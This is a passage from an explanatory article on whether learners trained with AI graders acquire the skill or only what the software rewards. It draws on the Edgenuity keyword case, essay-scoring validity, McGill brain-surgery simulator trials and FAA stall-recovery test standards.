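# When People Are Trained Against AI Graders, Do They Learn the Skill or the Grader?

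## What it means to learn the skill or the grader

An AI grader is software that scores a person's work. Schools use it to mark essays and short answers, testing companies use it to score spoken English, and some flight and surgical simulators use it to rate trainees. People who practise for these scores may learn the skill, learn what the software rewards, or do some of both. Researchers in educational measurement have studied the same problem in ordinary school tests for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

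One schoolboy's homework shows the difficulty. In 2020 the son of Dana Simmons, a historian at the University of California, got 50 out of 100 for his first short-answer history assignment. Edgenuity, an online learning platform, had marked it within seconds. According to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, Simmons worked out by trial and error what the software wanted, and the boy began to write two full sentences followed by a string of every word that might apply. His marks went to 100 on every assignment. For a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location, as Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* recounts, the string included wealth, caravan, ship, India and China. Edgenuity's own website gave the rule: an answer with at least one expected keyword earned 100 per cent, and an answer with none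 earned zero. (The first mark of 50 presumably averaged several questions.)

Simmons said that the boy went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". That may be right, but the marks cannot confirm it, and nobody gave him a second test. A pupil who had read the chapter and written a careful paragraph would also have got 100, and a pupil who comes up with "caravan" unaided probably knows something about Byzantine trade.

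### The terms

The *construct* is the skill an assessment is designed to measure. In the boy's homework, it was presumably the ability to explain a historical fact in writing. Software cannot measure that ability directly, so it uses a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for the skill. Here the proxy was the presence of a keyword. A *blind spot* is a difference in quality that is relevant to the skill but does not change the score. For example, Edgenuity's rule gave an argument and a list the same mark. *Gaming* means raising the score with a strategy that bypasses the skill, as the boy did with his list, whether or not the person intends to deceive anyone.

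*Narrowing* is harder to notice. Learners improve on what the grader scores while unscored parts of the skill stagnate or get worse, though nobody sets out to exploit anything. For example, a student whose software marks grammar but not argument might spend every revision on commas. *Washback* is the effect of a test on how people teach and study for it, as when a teacher sets a timed essay every Friday because the exam contains one. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024), a paper from the testing company Pearson, describes washback as positive, neutral or negative, depending on how well preparation for the test fits with learning the language.

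*Transfer* occurs when what someone learned in training carries over to new tasks, other raters or real work. A surgical trainee who is steadier in the operating theatre after weeks on a simulator shows transfer. An *independent measure* is a test of the same skill that the learner did not train on and that does not share the grader's proxies. For the boy, ten minutes of spoken questions from a history teacher would have been an independent measure.

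Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American testing organisation ETS, described two ways a test can miss its construct, and *Validity and Washback in Language Testing* (Messick, 1996) connects both to washback. *Construct under-representation* means that the test leaves out part of the skill. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that scores differ for reasons unrelated to the skill, such as typing speed in a history exam. Under-representation encourages narrowing, because time spent on the missing part earns no marks, and irrelevant variance encourages gaming, because something other than the skill does earn marks. Edgenuity's keyword rule had both faults. Messick advised test designers to reduce the two faults and expect better teaching to follow, rather than treat good teaching as proof of a good test.

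Two well-known laws also state the problem in general terms. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more that indicator attracts corruption and distorts the process it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, where contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. He still thought achievement tests could be valuable where teachers aimed at general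 competence. Neither law specifies how far a measure will degrade, and both leave room for pupils to learn something real in the meantime.

### How an AI grader produces a score

Some graders are software that applies fixed rules or thresholds written by a programmer or subject expert. A rule might require that an answer contain a keyword, that a submitted program return the right output, or that an aircraft stay within a set distance of its assigned altitude. Anyone who learns the rule knows exactly what the proxy is.

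Other graders use a model fitted to human marks. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025), in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, set out the traditional procedure. Specialists first build features that software can extract from a response, such as measures of grammar, style and organisation for an essay, or words per minute and average pause length for speech. Human raters mark a sample of responses. A statistical procedure, in the early systems often a linear regression, then finds the weights that best predict the human marks:

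predicted mark = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is the value of one feature in the response and each b is its weight. A new essay gets the mark the formula predicts. The ancestor of these systems, Project Essay Grade, dates from 1966 and used surface features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*). The fitting only requires a feature to correlate with good marks in the sample, whether or not it is part of good writing. Later versions replaced the hand-built features with thousands of short word sequences, or with a language model's internal numerical representations of text, and their weights are much harder to interpret. Designers of simulators can fit a model to recordings of experts and novices in a similar way.

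A language model with a rubric needs no such fitting, and nobody chooses the features. The user sends the model the essay, the scoring instructions and perhaps up to three marked examples, and the model generates a score as text. Casabianca and colleagues point out that this score is not a prediction of a human mark unless someone has fine-tuned the model by adjusting its weights with human-marked responses. The score can change considerably with the wording of the instructions and with the setting that controls how variable the model's output is. Such a grader very likely has proxies too, but neither its users nor the learners can look them up.

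### Why agreement with human marks is not enough

Developers usually defend a grader by showing that its marks match those of human raters. The most common statistic for essays is quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that the human marked i and the machine marked j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the difference, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

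Li and colleagues collected 65 studies of language models as essay graders and found agreement (kappa) from 0.00 to 0.97, with most values above 0.30. The studies mainly used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old, so the low end of that range is a poor guide to current graders. Agreement can be very good. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French certification essays, found that automated systems beat human raters on all its metrics.

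Even excellent agreement with human markers describes only the essays in the sample. Suppose that in ordinary essays length and quality correlate at 0.8, that human marks track quality perfectly, and that a grader scores by length alone. The grader's marks will then correlate with the human marks at 0.8, which looks respectable. If students learn that the grader rewards length and all of them pad their essays, the weak writers most of all, length will no longer predict quality very well and the correlation will drop. The grader won't have changed, and the published figure will still be true of the old essays. The size of the drop depends on how students use their limited hours, and they will tend to work on whatever raises their marks most per hour.

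The usual validation cannot detect the change, because developers test the grader on more essays of the same kind. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) reports that published correlations with human marks had risen from 0.23 to 0.8, but that researchers typically measured agreement on a held-back tenth of the same dataset. Very few publications from the preceding five years had tested anything else, although earlier studies had easily fooled the models. Walsh and Ivan (2026) raise the same concern in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, writing that automated scorers commonly do as well as trained raters or better, but that researchers have often found them vulnerable to features unrelated to what the test is meant to measure.

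Preparation can also lead people to produce work outside the range a scoring model was trained on. A conference paper, *Improving performance of automated scoring* (2013), warned that a model may become unstable when an essay's features fall outside the range of the training essays, and proposed sending such essays to a human. The French study found a related weakness, which high average agreement between models and human raters can hide. On essays that the raters disagreed about, the models still relied on linguistic features, while the raters seemed to use other information as well.

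A test can become misleading when the stakes are high, even if every item on it belongs to the skill. In a 2008 interview with Education Week, Daniel Koretz, who studies educational testing, compared a test to an opinion poll because both use a small sample to draw conclusions about something large. When much depends on the result, teachers have a reason to concentrate on the sampled material and drop the rest, and scores then rise more than learning does. Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001) therefore argued in *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* that traditional validation is inadequate for score gains, and proposed a separate framework to tell meaningful gains from inflated ones.

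The model case of such a check used ordinary multiple-choice tests rather than an AI grader. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third-graders in a large, poor urban school district in the United States that had replaced one commercial test with another after 1986. On the grade-equivalent scale, 0.1 is one school month, and the national midpoint for these pupils was 3.7. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 on the old test in its last year. The median fell to about 3.7 when the district introduced the new test, then climbed back to about 4.3 by 1990. That year the researchers gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools, and the median school scored 3.83.

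The gain on the new test did not carry over to the old one. Lower effort on a test without consequences does not seem to explain this. When the researchers gave another sample of pupils a parallel form of the new test, also without consequences, the results came within one month of the district's own. Because the old test was also multiple-choice, and so not fully independent, the researchers built a further test with open-ended questions on the same content and used pupils in other districts to adjust for its difficulty. In mathematics, pupils scored seven months lower on it than on the district's test. These results do not prove that pupils knew less mathematics in 1990 than in 1986, because preparation for the test then in use may have inflated the 1986 score by about four-tenths of a grade. The findings were preliminary and came from one grade in one district, and the pattern was less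 consistent in reading.

### Four questions, four outcomes

To find out what people learned from an AI grader, one has to ask:

1. Did the machine score rise?
2. Did an independent measure rise?
3. Did anything unscored get worse?
4. Did learners knowingly aim at the grader?

For the boy with the keyword lists, the answer to the first question is yes. The answer to the last is also yes, since he told a reporter, "I wanted to game it". Nobody collected evidence on the two questions in between. The answers to the four questions point to different outcomes, which can occur together in one learner.

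| Outcome | Machine score | Independent measure | Unscored parts of the skill | Aim at the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Rises | Rises | Hold steady or improve | Possible, but harmless |
| Narrowing | Rises | Rises less, or only on the scored parts | Stagnate or get worse | No intent to exploit |
| Gaming | Rises | Does not rise with it | May suffer from lost practice time | Usually, though some only follow a coach |
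| False belief about the grader | Does not rise because of the belief | Does not rise because of it | May get worse | Yes, but at the wrong target |

Hughes and Clesham report that some candidates for Pearson's English test speak robotically or imitate a British accent because someone told them that the scoring system prefers it. If that advice is mistaken, these candidates belong in the last row, because they have learned neither the skill nor the grader. Pearson has an interest in calling the advice mistaken, and only a test of the scorer could settle whether it is. The boundaries between the other rows can also blur, and Hughes and Clesham treat gaming itself as a spectrum.

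### Three grades of evidence

The weakest kind of evidence is a demonstration that a grader can be fooled. Ding, Riordan and colleagues (2020), in *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer*, generated artificial answers to standard short-answer questions and found automatic scorers surprisingly vulnerable to them. Test developers need such work, and Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, had already called it critical to investigate and manage this susceptibility as states adopted automated scoring. But no learners took part in the 2020 experiment, and learners may never discover a weakness that researchers can find.

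Seeing learners try to fool a grader is stronger evidence that they are learning the grader. Pupils described their keyword lists to reporters, and Pearson traced the memorised essay templates in its records to test-preparation websites and candidates' forums. But these attempts may fail, and a learner who fools the grader on one kind of question may still be learning the skill in the rest of the work. Edgenuity, for example, was used in more than 20,000 American schools, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, but short answers were only a small part of the work it set.

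The strongest grade of evidence is a measured effect on the skill. Showing one requires an independent measure like the one Koretz, Linn and colleagues used, and preferably a randomly assigned comparison group, because learners also improve through ordinary lessons and practice during the same weeks.

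## Surgical trainees coached by software on a brain-tumour simulator

Surgical training is one field where researchers have tried to collect this stronger kind of evidence. The most detailed trials come from the Neurosurgical Simulation and Artificial Intelligence Learning Centre at McGill University in Montreal. Researchers there built two AI graders for the same simulated brain operation, then ran randomised trials in which medical students trained with them.

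Trainees perform a subpial resection, in which the surgeon lifts the pia, a thin membrane on the surface of the brain, and removes the tumour underneath. They use the NeuroVR, a virtual-reality simulator with two handles that push back against the hand as tissue would. The dominant hand works an ultrasonic aspirator, which breaks up tissue and sucks it away. The other hand works bipolar forceps, which hold tissue aside and seal bleeding vessels. Trainees must remove the whole tumour with as little bleeding and damage to healthy tissue and blood vessels as possible.

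### How the Virtual Operative Assistant grades an operation

Mirchi, Bissonnette and colleagues (2020) describe the earlier grader in *The Virtual Operative Assistant*. They built it from the simulated operations of 50 people, of whom 28 were skilled (neurosurgeons, fellows and senior residents) and 22 were novices (junior residents and medical students).

The simulator logs 54 variables fifty times a second, including the position of each instrument and the size of the tumour. From these logs the researchers computed 270 metrics for each operation. A search program added and removed metrics one at a time, checking at each step how well the set separated the skilled people from the novices. It ended with four metrics: the maximum force on the forceps, the rate of bleeding, the average distance between the two instrument tips, and the average acceleration of the forceps.

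A support vector machine, a standard method for finding the boundary that best separates two labelled groups, gave each metric a weight:

score = b − 1.49 × tip distance − 0.60 × maximum force − 0.51 × bleeding rate − 0.27 × acceleration

Each metric enters the formula as the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the 50 participants, and b is a constant. The model classifies a trainee with a positive score as skilled and one with a negative score as a novice. To test the model, the researchers fitted it to 49 people at a time and used it to classify the one left out. It correctly classified all 28 skilled participants and 18 of the 22 novices, or 92 per cent overall.

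Under the formula alone, a trainee could offset a fault on one metric with a strength on another. Holding the tips one standard deviation closer than average adds 1.49 to the score, which more than cancels the 1.20 lost by pressing two standard deviations too hard. The Virtual Operative Assistant therefore requires a pass on each metric separately, in two steps. After an operation, the trainee first sees the results for the two safety metrics, force and bleeding, each on a scale with a red and a green zone. Trainees in the red on either must repeat the operation, and those who pass both go on to the movement metrics, tip distance and acceleration. For each metric, the software also gives spoken and written advice and shows a video of a skilled surgeon. Safety comes first because the neurosurgeons whom Mirchi and colleagues consulted thought it should, even though tip distance had by far the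 largest weight.

The line between red and green is the average of all 50 participants, including novices, so "expert level" is a less demanding target than it sounds. All four weights are negative, so less force, less blood, less distance between the instruments and less acceleration always improve the score. None of the four metrics measures how much tumour the trainee has removed. Someone who held the two instruments close together and barely touched the brain should therefore be rated as skilled.

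This blind spot is theoretical, and no one has reported a student exploiting it. Mirchi and colleagues raised the general concern, asking whether such a platform makes people more skilled or merely shows them how to "cheat" the algorithm. They called for tests of whether the expertise transfers to real life.

### What changed besides the four targets

The first trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), randomly assigned 70 medical students with no surgical experience to three groups. Twenty-three trained with the Virtual Operative Assistant, 24 received remote feedback from a senior neurosurgery resident who watched them on a screen, and 23 received no feedback. Everyone did five practice operations of five minutes each, with five minutes in between for feedback or reflection, and then a more realistic operation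 of 13 minutes.

All 23 students in the software group passed the safety step, but only 14 completed the movement step. The group did better than both other groups on three of the four target metrics. Bleeding rates varied too widely among students for any difference to show.

A year later, Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2023), in *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies*, looked more closely at the 46 students in the software group and the group without feedback. They wanted to know how the students' performance had changed on the parts of the operation that the software did not coach. They compared each student's first and fifth practice operations on 180 of the 270 metrics, dropping the 90 that describe the suctioning of blood because blood loss varied so much. As benchmarks, they used the results of 14 practising neurosurgeons who had performed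 the same task for an earlier study.

As a group, the coached students reached the surgeons' benchmarks on the four metrics they had been working on. Between the first and fifth operations, 62 metrics changed significantly in the coached group. Ten of those also changed in the control group, leaving 52 unintended changes that appeared only with coaching. The table gives the most important of these, with each gap between the groups shown as a percentage of the surgeons' average.

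| Measure at the fifth practice operation | Coached group compared with controls | Coached group compared with surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of damage to healthy tissue | Lower, by 76% of the surgeons' average | Reached the benchmark |
| Widest gap between the instruments | Smaller, by 97% | Reached the benchmark |
| Speed of the dominant hand | Slower, by 48% | Below the surgeons' range |
| Acceleration of the dominant hand | Lower, by 35% | Below the surgeons' range |
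| Rate of tumour removal | Lower, by 32% | Further below the benchmark |

With practice alone, students in the control group became faster at removing tumour but did more damage to healthy brain. The coached students did less damage than when they started, but their rate of tumour removal did not significantly improve.

### How solid the finding is

Fazlollahi and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests, reasoning that a correction might hide important effects. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about nine of 180 tests would be significant by chance in a group where nothing had changed. The coached group had 62 significant results, which chance is unlikely to explain.

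The number 52 still deserves little weight. Many of the metrics are closely related. For example, a hand's speed over the whole operation and its speed during tumour removal count as two metrics, though a student who slows down will nearly always change both. The criterion for counting a metric is also loose, because its change only has to be significant in one group and not in the other. P-values of .04 and .06 would be enough, even though the two groups would hardly differ.

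Direct comparisons between the groups are better evidence. At the fifth operation, the groups differed on healthy tissue, both dominant-hand measures and tumour removal, each with a p-value below .001. A strict correction for 180 tests would require a value below about .0003, so the four results might not all pass, but none is borderline. The evidence that the coached group itself improved on healthy tissue is weaker (p = .04), and much of the gap on that measure opened because the controls got worse.

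In the 2022 trial, human experts who did not know which group each student was in watched videos of the realistic operation and rated them on the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS), a standard scale for surgeons that here ran from 1 to 7. They rated the coached students above the controls by 1.35 points for economy of movement, 1.17 for respect for tissue and 1.04 for overall performance. The global rating differed by only 0.78 points, which just missed statistical significance (p = .07).

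Students whose dominant hand had become slow, and who removed less tumour per minute, got better marks for economy of movement. Fazlollahi and colleagues took this as a sign that single metrics miss how movements work together, which is plausible, since a slow hand can make few wasted movements. But the metrics also come from a different operation than the marks. They were recorded in the fifth practice run, which had a five-minute limit, while the raters watched the 13-minute realistic run. Nobody has published the tumour-removal figures for the realistic run.

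### Narrowing or a safer style?

The coached students may have learned to operate more safely, and worked more slowly because they were being careful. A beginner operating near healthy brain tissue probably should be slow. The neurosurgeons who advised on the software put safety first, and the blinded raters noticed the students' respect for tissue. If so, the students would get faster with experience.

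The figures give this reading some support. The coached students' removal rates were lower than the controls' by 4.9 of the simulator's units for tumour and 7.0 for healthy tissue. Competent operators remove more tumour than healthy tissue (the surgeons averaged about 15 and 9 units), so if the students had simply done less of everything, the gap should have been larger for tumour. Provided that both rates cover the same stretch of the operation, the students were more selective as well as less active.

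The case for narrowing is that the grader gave no credit for removing the tumour, which is the purpose of the operation. Over five attempts, students with no teacher got faster at removing it, while students coached by the software did not. Slower removal isn't strictly necessary for safety, since the surgeons matched the coached students on healthy tissue while removing tumour considerably faster. The coached students' dominant hand also moved away from the expert pattern, and the software had given no instruction about that hand's speed.

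The wording of the feedback may explain part of this. Fazlollahi and colleagues point out that the software gave feedback only after the operation had ended, and that its only advice was to reduce force and acceleration. A surgeon standing beside the student might have said to ease off near the vessel and speed up in the middle of the tumour. Without that distinction, students are likely to reduce both throughout the operation.

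Both descriptions seem right. The coached students learned a safer style, which is part of the skill, but they did not improve on a part that nobody scored, which is narrowing in the sense used here. Gaming is a poor description, because the students had not been told the metrics beforehand and afterwards worked towards the targets on the screen as any pupil would. The study cannot settle whether the slowness lasts, because training took a single session. A longer trial could add tumour removal to the targets once students had passed the safety step. If they then sped up without doing more damage, the slowness was a stage in learning.

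### A grader that speaks during the operation

The laboratory's later grader, the Intelligent Continuous Expertise Monitoring System (ICEMS), gives feedback while the student operates. One neural network, trained on recordings of neurosurgeons and medical students, rates the performance five times a second on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert). Five others track bleeding risk, the risk of injury to healthy tissue, the force on each instrument and the distance between the instruments. When a student strays more than one standard deviation from the expert level for at least a second, a recorded voice gives one of six instructions, such as to keep the instruments closer together. Another is to press harder with the forceps, so the advice is no longer always to do less.

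*Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) compared this system with human teaching. It analysed 97 medical students in three randomly assigned groups. Thirty-three heard the ICEMS voice during practice and watched clips of their errors afterwards. Thirty-two had a neurosurgery resident beside them who could talk, explain strategy and demonstrate. The other 32 saw only their scores and the expert benchmarks after each operation.

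At the fifth practice operation, the ICEMS group scored 0.33 higher than the group with a human teacher and 0.27 higher than the group that saw only scores. But ICEMS produced those scores and was also giving its group spoken prompts during the operation, so the higher scores don't show whether the students had learned to operate better without prompts. On the realistic operation, which everyone performed without help, the three groups' ICEMS scores did not differ significantly.

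Human teaching also had a drawback, since students pressed harder with the forceps than they had at baseline and put healthy tissue at greater risk, according to the system's measures. Yilmaz and colleagues suggest that a teacher watching a screen cannot see how much force a student is using, which is a fair argument for giving teachers data from the instruments.

*Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, by Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (JAMA Surgery, August 2025), reports a further trial, which compared three groups totalling 87 medical students. ICEMS detected the errors in all three groups, and only the delivery of the feedback differed. Thirty students heard the software's voice, 29 heard a resident read out the software's exact words, and 28 heard a resident who saw the same alerts but gave the advice in his or her own words.

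The students whose teacher spoke freely did best, scoring 0.26 above the software-only group on the fifth practice operation and 0.20 above it on the realistic one. On a sixth practice run without feedback, the overall scores did not differ significantly, which Giglio and colleagues say may be due to fatigue. A single resident taught the whole free-speaking group, while two other residents read the script, so some of the free-speaking group's advantage may be due to that resident's teaching ability.

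### Who gave the marks

Some results in these trials come from the laboratory's own software, and others come from human experts who did not know how a student had trained. The two sets of results compare as follows for the realistic operation at the end of each trial.

| Trial | Groups, in order | ICEMS score | Blinded human rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, 70 students | Virtual Operative Assistant; remote teacher; no feedback | First group ahead by 0.53 and 0.49 | 4.63; 4.40; 3.86 (no significant difference) |
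| 2024, 97 students | ICEMS voice; teacher in person; scores only | −0.23; −0.26; −0.34 (no significant difference) | 4.30; 4.11; 3.47 (ICEMS voice ahead of scores only) |
| 2025, 87 students | Teacher speaking freely; teacher reading script; ICEMS voice | −0.14; −0.32; −0.35 (first group ahead of both) | None |

In both trials that used software scores and human ratings, the two measures gave different results on whether the training had an effect. In 2022 the software, ICEMS, found a large advantage for the students coached by the Virtual Operative Assistant, but the human raters' global scores did not clearly confirm it. One likely reason is that the Virtual Operative Assistant had coached students on four of the 16 metrics ICEMS then used. The human raters' scale, OSATS, also overlapped with the training, because the remote teachers had based their feedback on all six of its categories.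 Fazlollahi and colleagues acknowledge both overlaps and report that ICEMS did not detect improvements in the remotely taught group that appeared in the OSATS ratings.

In 2024 the pattern reversed. On the realistic operation, the software's scores showed no difference between the groups, but human assessors rated the ICEMS group above the group that saw only scores, and gave it higher marks than the human-taught group for controlling bleeding. This is the best evidence in the series that students learned something from ICEMS beyond how to score well on it.

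The human ratings are not very strong evidence, because the two raters hardly agreed with each other. Their exact marks matched about as often as chance would predict (a kappa of 0.02), and the correlation between their rankings was only 0.26, so the average of their ratings is a noisy measure. Noise tends to hide real differences, so the differences that did emerge still count as some evidence. The finding that software and human teachers produced "similar" ratings is weaker evidence, since a measure this noisy would make many unequal groups look similar. Yilmaz and colleagues also suggest that the ICEMS score might be used interchangeably with the human one, based on a correlation of 0.22 between them. At that level, one ranking accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other.

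The 2025 trial has no human ratings, so its main results show only that students moved closer to what ICEMS scores as expert. A November 2025 follow-up of the same 87 students, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance*, offers a partial check. Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues counted the instructions each group had needed and looked at the simulator's raw measurements instead of the ICEMS scores.

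Over four practice operations, the software-only group triggered 1,464 instructions (about 49 per student), the scripted group 1,183 (about 41) and the free-speaking group 728 (about 26). Fewer instructions mean fewer errors as ICEMS defines them. The raw measurements during practice were mostly consistent with this. The free-speaking group removed less healthy tissue than the software-only group, held the instruments closer together and pressed less hard with the aspirator.

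There was much less agreement on the realistic operation. Giglio and colleagues had reported that ICEMS estimated lower risks of bleeding and tissue injury for the free-speaking group than for the software-only group. When Davidovic and colleagues measured blood loss and healthy tissue removed in the simulation, they found no significant difference between the groups. Only the force on the aspirator differed, by 0.04 newtons. With about 29 students in each group, the study could have missed a real difference. Still, the free-speaking group's advantage was clear in the estimated risks, which are a proxy for harm, but not in the harm measured in the simulation.

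None of these later trials reported how much tumour the students removed, which had lagged in the 2023 analysis. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that both ICEMS and the human rating scale focus on instrument handling, and that a trainee may handle the instruments correctly without removing enough tumour. Because the human ratings can miss this problem too, they are not a fully independent measure.

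### From the simulator to the operating theatre

All of these students started and finished their training on the same machine. Earlier studies tested whether simulator practice helps in real surgery, and the best-known one involved keyhole gallbladder removal. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance*, Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues (2002) randomly assigned 16 surgical residents to two groups. Eight practised on a simulator called MIST VR until they reached a level set by experienced keyhole surgeons, and eight did not. All of them then operated on real patients. The residents with simulator training made significantly fewer errors and varied less in their performance, according to the summary in the literature review *The role of simulation in the development of technical competence*. The same review lists a 2004 trial with 20 surgical trainees, also tested on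 patients, in which simulator training improved operating time, errors and economy of movement.

MIST VR counts as an AI grader in the broad sense, because trainees had to reach fixed score thresholds. Residents who practised until they reached them performed better in the operating theatre, which is the clearest case in surgery of a machine score and a real skill improving together. But MIST VR drilled a basic task with the instruments and did not judge whole operations.

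Another trial with that simulator, included in *Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of simulation-based training in keyhole surgery, had a less favourable result. Participants' MIST VR scores predicted how well they would later operate on pigs, but training on the simulator did not improve their surgery. A score can thus be a good measure of skill even when training on the test does little to improve that skill. Similarly, a vocabulary test may identify good readers, though memorising the word list would not make someone a good reader.

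*Immersive Extended Reality (I-XR) in Medical and Nursing for Skill Competency*, a systematic review, describes a German trial with 100 medical students. It compares 40 students who had trained on a simulator and a simple practice box with 20 who had no training. On a dead pig's gallbladder, the trained students were about a quarter faster and made 683 movements on average, against 871 for the untrained students. The groups did not differ significantly on two rating scales for surgical quality, one of them OSATS. The trained students may well have improved on speed and number of movements because these are easy for software to measure and simulators reward them, though the review does not say which scores these students saw in training.

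*Training on a virtual reality laparoscopic simulator improves performance* (Ohtake, Makiyama and colleagues, 2021) studied 12 urology residents who each performed a complete operation, removing a kidney from a live pig. Six had first trained on LapPASS, a Japanese simulator, and six had not. An experienced surgeon who did not know who had trained rated the operations on five qualities.

The trained residents' simulator score for kidney removal rose by about 70 points. On the pigs, they were rated higher for efficiency (3.3 against 2.3), but the differences in ratings for autonomy, two-handed dexterity, depth perception and tissue handling were not significant, nor was the difference in operating time. The researchers concluded that the training had improved performance in an actual operation. The support for that is slim, because only one of the five ratings differed significantly and they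 did not correct for multiple tests.

The rise of 70 points is also less impressive than it looks. LapPASS stops the operation and awards zero if there is too much bleeding, which happened to five of the six residents in the training group on their first attempt. Avoiding that one mistake would have raised their scores a lot. The residents were not randomly assigned to groups either. The trained residents came from the university hospital, and the others came from an affiliated hospital where frequent training was impractical. With six people in each group, though, the study could only have detected a very large effect, and it had been planned around a 40-minute difference in operating time. The trained group's average was higher on all five ratings, so the result is compatible with useful transfer or with very little.

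*Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology*, a recent systematic review, reached a similar conclusion. It used GRADE, a standard system for rating how far a body of medical evidence can be trusted. It found low-certainty evidence that virtual-reality training improves performance on simulators, and very-low-certainty evidence that the skills carry over to real operations. It also found two small studies of patient outcomes, neither with a control group. The results generally favoured the training, and the "very low" rating means that confidence in them is limited, not that the skills fail to transfer.

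Research on AI in surgical training is newer and no stronger. Escobar-Castillejos, Barrera-Animas and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming Surgical Training With AI Techniques for Training, Assessment, and Evaluation*, reviewed 56 studies and found small samples, no standard measures and too little testing of the models on outside data. Tene, Valverde Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence applications in surgical education and training*, classified the reported effects in 21 studies as "positive" in 76 per cent and "increased" in 24 per cent, with no null or harmful results. Since the field consists of small, single-centre studies that report only successes, some failures have probably gone unpublished.

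Most of the trials that followed people into real operations compared simulator training with no simulator training, so they cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of hours spent holding the instruments. The 2022 McGill trial could separate them, because its control group did the same practice without feedback, but it tested trainees only on the simulator. Mirchi and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they had designed a randomised trial to assess trainees in live operations. Five years later, Giglio and colleagues described studies on animal brain tissue as still in development.

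## Pilots graded in flight simulators

Airline pilots also train and take tests in simulators, and in the tests for stall recovery a scoring rule worked against the skill. Human examiners, not AI, applied that rule, so the case shows only how a numerical proxy can affect training. Software has also scored simulator flights since at least the 1970s. As with the surgical trials, the question about studies of this software is whether anyone checked what trainees had learned apart from the score.

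### Why recovering from a stall costs height

A wing meets the oncoming air at an angle, which pilots call the *angle of attack*. The lift it produces is:

lift = ½ × ρ × V² × S × C

Here ρ is air density, V is the aircraft's speed, S is the wing area, and C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the angle of attack. In level flight, lift has to match the aircraft's weight. If the aircraft slows, V² falls, and the pilot or autopilot compensates by raising the nose, which increases the angle of attack and therefore C. This only works up to a critical angle. Beyond it, air stops flowing smoothly over the top of the wing, C drops, and the aircraft stalls. Pulling the nose up further deepens the stall.

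Many airliners have a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column as the wing nears its critical angle of attack. Some also have a stick pusher, which moves the column forward to bring the nose down.

To recover, the pilot lowers the nose until the angle of attack is safely below the critical angle. The aircraft then descends and gains speed. If engine thrust just balances drag, the height it needs to accelerate from V₁ to V₂ is:

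height lost = (V₂² − V₁²) / 2g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Accelerating from 120 to 150 knots costs about 360 feet, however skilled the pilot. Extra thrust reduces the cost, but a jet near its maximum altitude has little thrust to spare.

### How "minimal" became a number of feet

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, publishes the standards for pilots' practical tests. Under its standard for airline transport pilots, candidates had to recover from an approaching stall with "minimal loss of altitude", which left examiners to judge how small a loss was possible in the circumstances.

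Some training programmes replaced that judgement with a number. The FAA's one-page safety alert, *Possible Misinterpretation of the Practical Test Standards* (2010), described a survey of stall training. Some programmes put too much stress on holding altitude during the recovery, and some used a fixed number of feet as the criterion. The FAA explained that the word "minimal" was meant to allow for differences in entry altitude, weight, bank angle, air density, and flap and landing gear position. A heavy aircraft in a turn will lose more altitude than a light one flying level, even if both pilots do everything right.

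A fixed limit on altitude loss is easy to check on the altimeter and treats every candidate alike, but a pilot can meet it with the wrong response to a stall warning. Suppose the limit is 100 feet and two pilots feel the stick shaker, which goes off before the wing has stalled. One lowers the nose at once, loses 250 feet and fails. The other holds the nose where it is and applies full throttle. The aircraft may well accelerate out of danger with hardly any loss of height, in which case this pilot passes.

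The pilot who passed has practised a recovery that depends on having spare engine power and on acting before the stall starts, so it may fail at high altitude or in a full stall. The FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2015) explains that it can also make the problem worse, because full thrust at low speed can push the nose up strongly if the engines are mounted below the wings.

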